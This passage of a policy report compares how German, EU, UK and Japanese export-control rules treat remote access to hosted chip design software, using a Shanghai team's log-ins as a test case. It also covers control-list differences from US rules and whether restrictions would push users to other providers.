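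Access to hosted software could mean obtaining the software or just using it. In a recital to its export control regulation, the European Union (2021) called for general licenses or "harmonised interpretations" for some transmissions, including those to a cloud, but companies are still waiting for a common answer on hosted programs. In *Export controls in the context of cloud computing* (2025), AmCham EU, which represents American companies in Europe, repeated a 2021 request that the Commission explain what counts as an export in the cloud and who the exporter is. In April 2026 the German digital industry association Bitkom was still asking for binding EU guidelines on IaaS, PaaS and SaaS (*Reform der Exportkontrolle digitaler Technologien*, 2026).

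The industry favours a rule close to the American one. Under DIGITALEUROPE's *Proposed guidelines on export controls for intangible technology transfers* (2025), there would be no export "when the software is provided as a service", as long as the user doesn't receive the software or get access to its code. The trade association argues that the key question is whether someone has transmitted the software out of the EU. That argument is weaker in Europe than in the United States because the EU regulation expressly covers making software available as well as transmitting it.

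The Commission may settle the matter after its current evaluation of the regulation. It took comments from 23 July to 15 October 2026, according to the European Commission's *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence*. For now, national authorities apply the phrase as they understand it, so a company could get different answers in different member states.

### Germany's answer

In its leaflet *Immaterieller Technologietransfer (ITT)* (2024), the German licensing authority, BAFA, accepts that a SaaS customer doesn't possess the program. But it considers a customer who can use the program at any time to be in practically the same position as one who possesses it. BAFA therefore thinks the provider can be making the software available, and so exporting it, without offering a download. Critics of BIS make the same argument when they say that the user gets the whole benefit of the software.

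In one BAFA example that closely resembles chip design, a German company puts listed software for designing and optimizing engines on a server outside the EU, and users feed it equations and measurements. BAFA counts both placing the software on the server and giving people in other non-EU countries access to it as exports. Users who upload listed technology to that server are usually exporters too. If the provider sends back listed results, it may also be giving technical assistance, which has its own rules. The layout of a phone processor probably wouldn't raise the technical assistance issue, since it is unlikely to be on the EU list.

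In the test case, the Munich company would therefore probably need a license before letting the Shanghai team log in. The EU requires a license to export listed software to anyone in China, so it wouldn't matter that the team's employer isn't on the US Entity List. BAFA could grant the license.

The company could reasonably argue that it doesn't need a licence. Elsewhere in the leaflet, BAFA describes making technology available as letting it out of one's hands, so that one can no longer control or prevent later access. That description fits a hosted design tool poorly, because the vendor can close an account at any time, although BAFA's section on SaaS plainly covers such a tool. The leaflet isn't legally binding, and BAFA warns that courts and prosecutors may interpret the rules differently, but a company that ignored it would be taking a considerable risk. *Nutzung von Cloud-Diensten im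 Kontext des Außenwirtschaftsrechts* (2025), from the German university OVGU, similarly tells researchers that an export occurs as soon as people from non-EU countries can access the relevant software or know-how.

BAFA makes one exception for SaaS. Giving access to an application isn't an export if the only listed software involved is the encryption that protects the user's connection to it. Without this exception, a provider might need a license to offer foreigners an ordinary accounting program over a secure connection.

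### The UK's guidance on access from abroad

The British government's guidance, *Exporting military or dual-use technology* (2021), also applies export controls to "access to controlled technology by persons located overseas", wherever the server is. If someone in the UK uploads controlled technology and an intended recipient abroad reads it, the uploader needs a license for the recipient's country. Sharing a screen can also be a transfer. The rules cover technology of American origin once it is in the UK.

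But this guidance is about technology, not software. The London company would clearly need a license to show the Shanghai team controlled process data, but it is much less clear whether the company would need one to let the team run a program.

The evidence for the UK is limited and mixed. The University of Cambridge's *Guidance for technology and software controls* (2025), which covers software as well as technology, warns staff that export controls can apply to items they access remotely. Global Sanctions, a legal information site, writes that SaaS isn't generally considered an export if no executable software changes hands, though it seems to be describing export controls in general. The UK's dual-use law derives from a 2009 EU regulation that already included the words about making software available electronically, so British officials could adopt BAFA's reasoning without new legislation.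 Until they do, the London company probably doesn't need a license for the program itself, but it would be sensible to ask.

### Japan's broader idea of providing a program

Japan controls programs together with technology under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. A company needs permission from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) for a transaction meant to provide a listed program to someone abroad. In its guidance, METI treats technology as provided once another person can use it.

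On that definition, the Osaka company probably needs permission to let the Shanghai team use the tool, even if the team can't download it. The definition could be read more narrowly to exclude a team that only uses a service and never has the program at its disposal, but METI's focus on use makes that reading harder to defend in Japan than in the United States.

Under the rules of Japan's METI, a Japanese company that keeps its own controlled data on a foreign server generally doesn't need permission, as long as the contract is only for storage and the company doesn't intend to give anyone else the data. The UK takes a similar position when only people in the UK later open the files. Germany's BAFA is stricter. It compares such storage to sending a sealed package to a warehouse abroad, which is an export even if nobody opens the package.

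### Which tools the allies control

These rules apply only if the tool is on the relevant control list. The 2021 Wassenaar decision on gate-all-around design software was a political commitment, so each member had to put it into its own law. According to the European Commission's *2022 Update of the EU Control List of Dual-Use Items* (2023), the EU did so through a regulation published on 11 January 2023. That was about three months after the US control took effect. The UK has added the software to its list under the same number, 3D006. Japan took part in the Wassenaar decision and normally updates its own list to match.

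The lists may still differ in practice. The EU and the UK also limit the entry to "specially designed" software, but they haven't adopted the two-step American definition of that phrase. A vendor that used the American definition to release a general-purpose tool from control couldn't assume that BAFA, Germany's export control agency, would agree.

The gap is probably wider for the multi-die and multipatterning tools that BIS added in December 2024, because BIS adopted those controls outside the Wassenaar process. The EU's updates generally follow decisions by international groups or commitments that its members have made within Wassenaar, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reported that the latest update, in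 September 2026, added some chipmaking equipment and advanced computing chips. A multipatterning tool that isn't on the EU list would generally need no German license, regardless of how BAFA interprets remote access, unless the vendor knew of a sensitive use such as a weapons program.

| Host and staff in | Is letting the Shanghai team run the tool an export? | How settled is this? | Is gate-all-around design software controlled? |
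|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Probably yes | Clear in BAFA's leaflet, which isn't binding | Yes, under the EU list updated in January 2023 |
| Other EU countries | Depends on the national authority | Unsettled | Yes, under the same list |
| United Kingdom | Probably not for the program, but yes for controlled technology on the screen | Unsettled for the program | Yes, under 3D006 |
| Japan | Probably yes | Follows from METI's idea of providing a program, but open to argument | Agreed in Wassenaar in December 2021 |
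| United States | No | Settled in BIS guidance, but not by a court | Yes, since October 2022 |

### An American tool on a European server

US law treats an American chip design tool hosted in Munich the same way as one hosted in Malaysia. The vendor exports the tool by copying it to the server, and may need a license to do so. Under BIS's 2014 opinion, an engineer who logs in from Shanghai does not cause a reexport to China. Copying the tool from Munich to Malaysia would be a reexport.

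A tool developed abroad can also be subject to the EAR if controlled American components make up more than a set share of its value, usually 25 percent, or if the tool falls under one of the rules on foreign products made with American technology. US law may therefore apply to a European or Japanese vendor.

The Munich server alone may not mean that the vendor needs a German license, because BAFA generally looks at where the person who grants access is, not where the server is. The vendor would probably need a license if its Munich office issued the accounts, but if staff in Oregon issued them, it could argue that the decisive act took place outside Germany. BIS looks mainly at where the program goes, so an American vendor with a German server might not need a license from either government.

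BAFA could dispute this argument. In the summary of its cloud computing section, it treats giving people outside the EU access to technology on a server in Germany as an export, without adding that the person granting access must be in Germany. The equivalent argument looks stronger in the UK, because British guidance doesn't require a license for storing technology that someone uploaded from abroad to a British server, or for transferring it onward.

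Suppose an employee in Munich issues accounts for an American tool that has never left the United States. BAFA says that granting access from Germany isn't an export when the technology came to a non-EU server from another non-EU country, and the same reasoning should apply to a tool that never moved. The employee might still be brokering, which can require a separate license. If the company had instead developed the tool in Germany and then moved it to an American server, BAFA would count both the move and the later access as exports, so a German vendor can't avoid BAFA's rules just by renting servers in the United States.

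### Would users simply go elsewhere?

The claim that a US rule would push users elsewhere comes mostly from the debate about AI chips. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, describes several ways this could happen. If the United States restricted only foreign data centers, Chinese companies could rent from American ones. Customer checks could lead foreign data centers to buy fewer American chips and more Chinese ones, and stricter controls could encourage Beijing to become self-sufficient sooner.

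Chinese companies choose among providers in different countries when they rent computing power. Tan mentions a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider. He also thinks Chinese companies probably prefer data centers outside the United States because Washington has less power to collect intelligence there. A chip designer might prefer a server in Malaysia for the same reason.

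The effect of a US rule on design software would depend largely on whether it covered the server or the tool. If it covered only servers in the United States, an American vendor could move its Chinese accounts to servers in Malaysia, once it had permission to send the tool there. If it covered only tools installed abroad, the vendor would move the accounts back to servers in Oregon. The House version of RASA would let BIS avoid both problems by regulating access to the tool wherever the server is. If BIS did so, the team in Shanghai would have to change tools.

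Changing tools is much harder. eeNews Europe's *US restricts wide bandgap materials and EDA tools for 3nm chips* names Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA as the suppliers of gate-all-around design software. Siemens EDA has a German parent, but it grew out of Mentor Graphics, an American company Siemens bought in 2017, and BIS included it in the letters of May 2025. Switching to it is therefore unlikely to avoid US law. If the customer found a tool outside US law, the rules in Munich or Osaka would matter more, and on the readings above the customer might need a license there too.

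A foreign host that already had a copy of an American tool could ignore a US rule and quietly serve a few customers for a while. But it could hardly build a large business without new license keys from the vendor and current process design kits (PDKs) from foundries.

The longer-term risk of helping Chinese vendors comes largely from existing controls, because Chinese companies already need substitutes for copies of 3D006 tools. Blocking hosted access would add to that demand, but perhaps not by much if few Chinese companies use it now. The effect would be larger if BIS also used the House bill to restrict simpler tools.

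Tan also expects objections from countries that host data centers, because checks on customers would lose them business and extend American authority over infrastructure on their soil. A narrow rule on gate-all-around tools should draw fewer objections. It would mainly bind three vendors that already deal with BIS, and Germany at least would find it hard to object in principle to licensing remote use when BAFA thinks German law already requires it. European companies might welcome such a rule, since DIGITALEUROPE complains that differences between the EU and its allies leave them at a disadvantage. For example, a vendor in Munich may now need a license to give a team in Shanghai an account when its competitor in Oregon doesn't.
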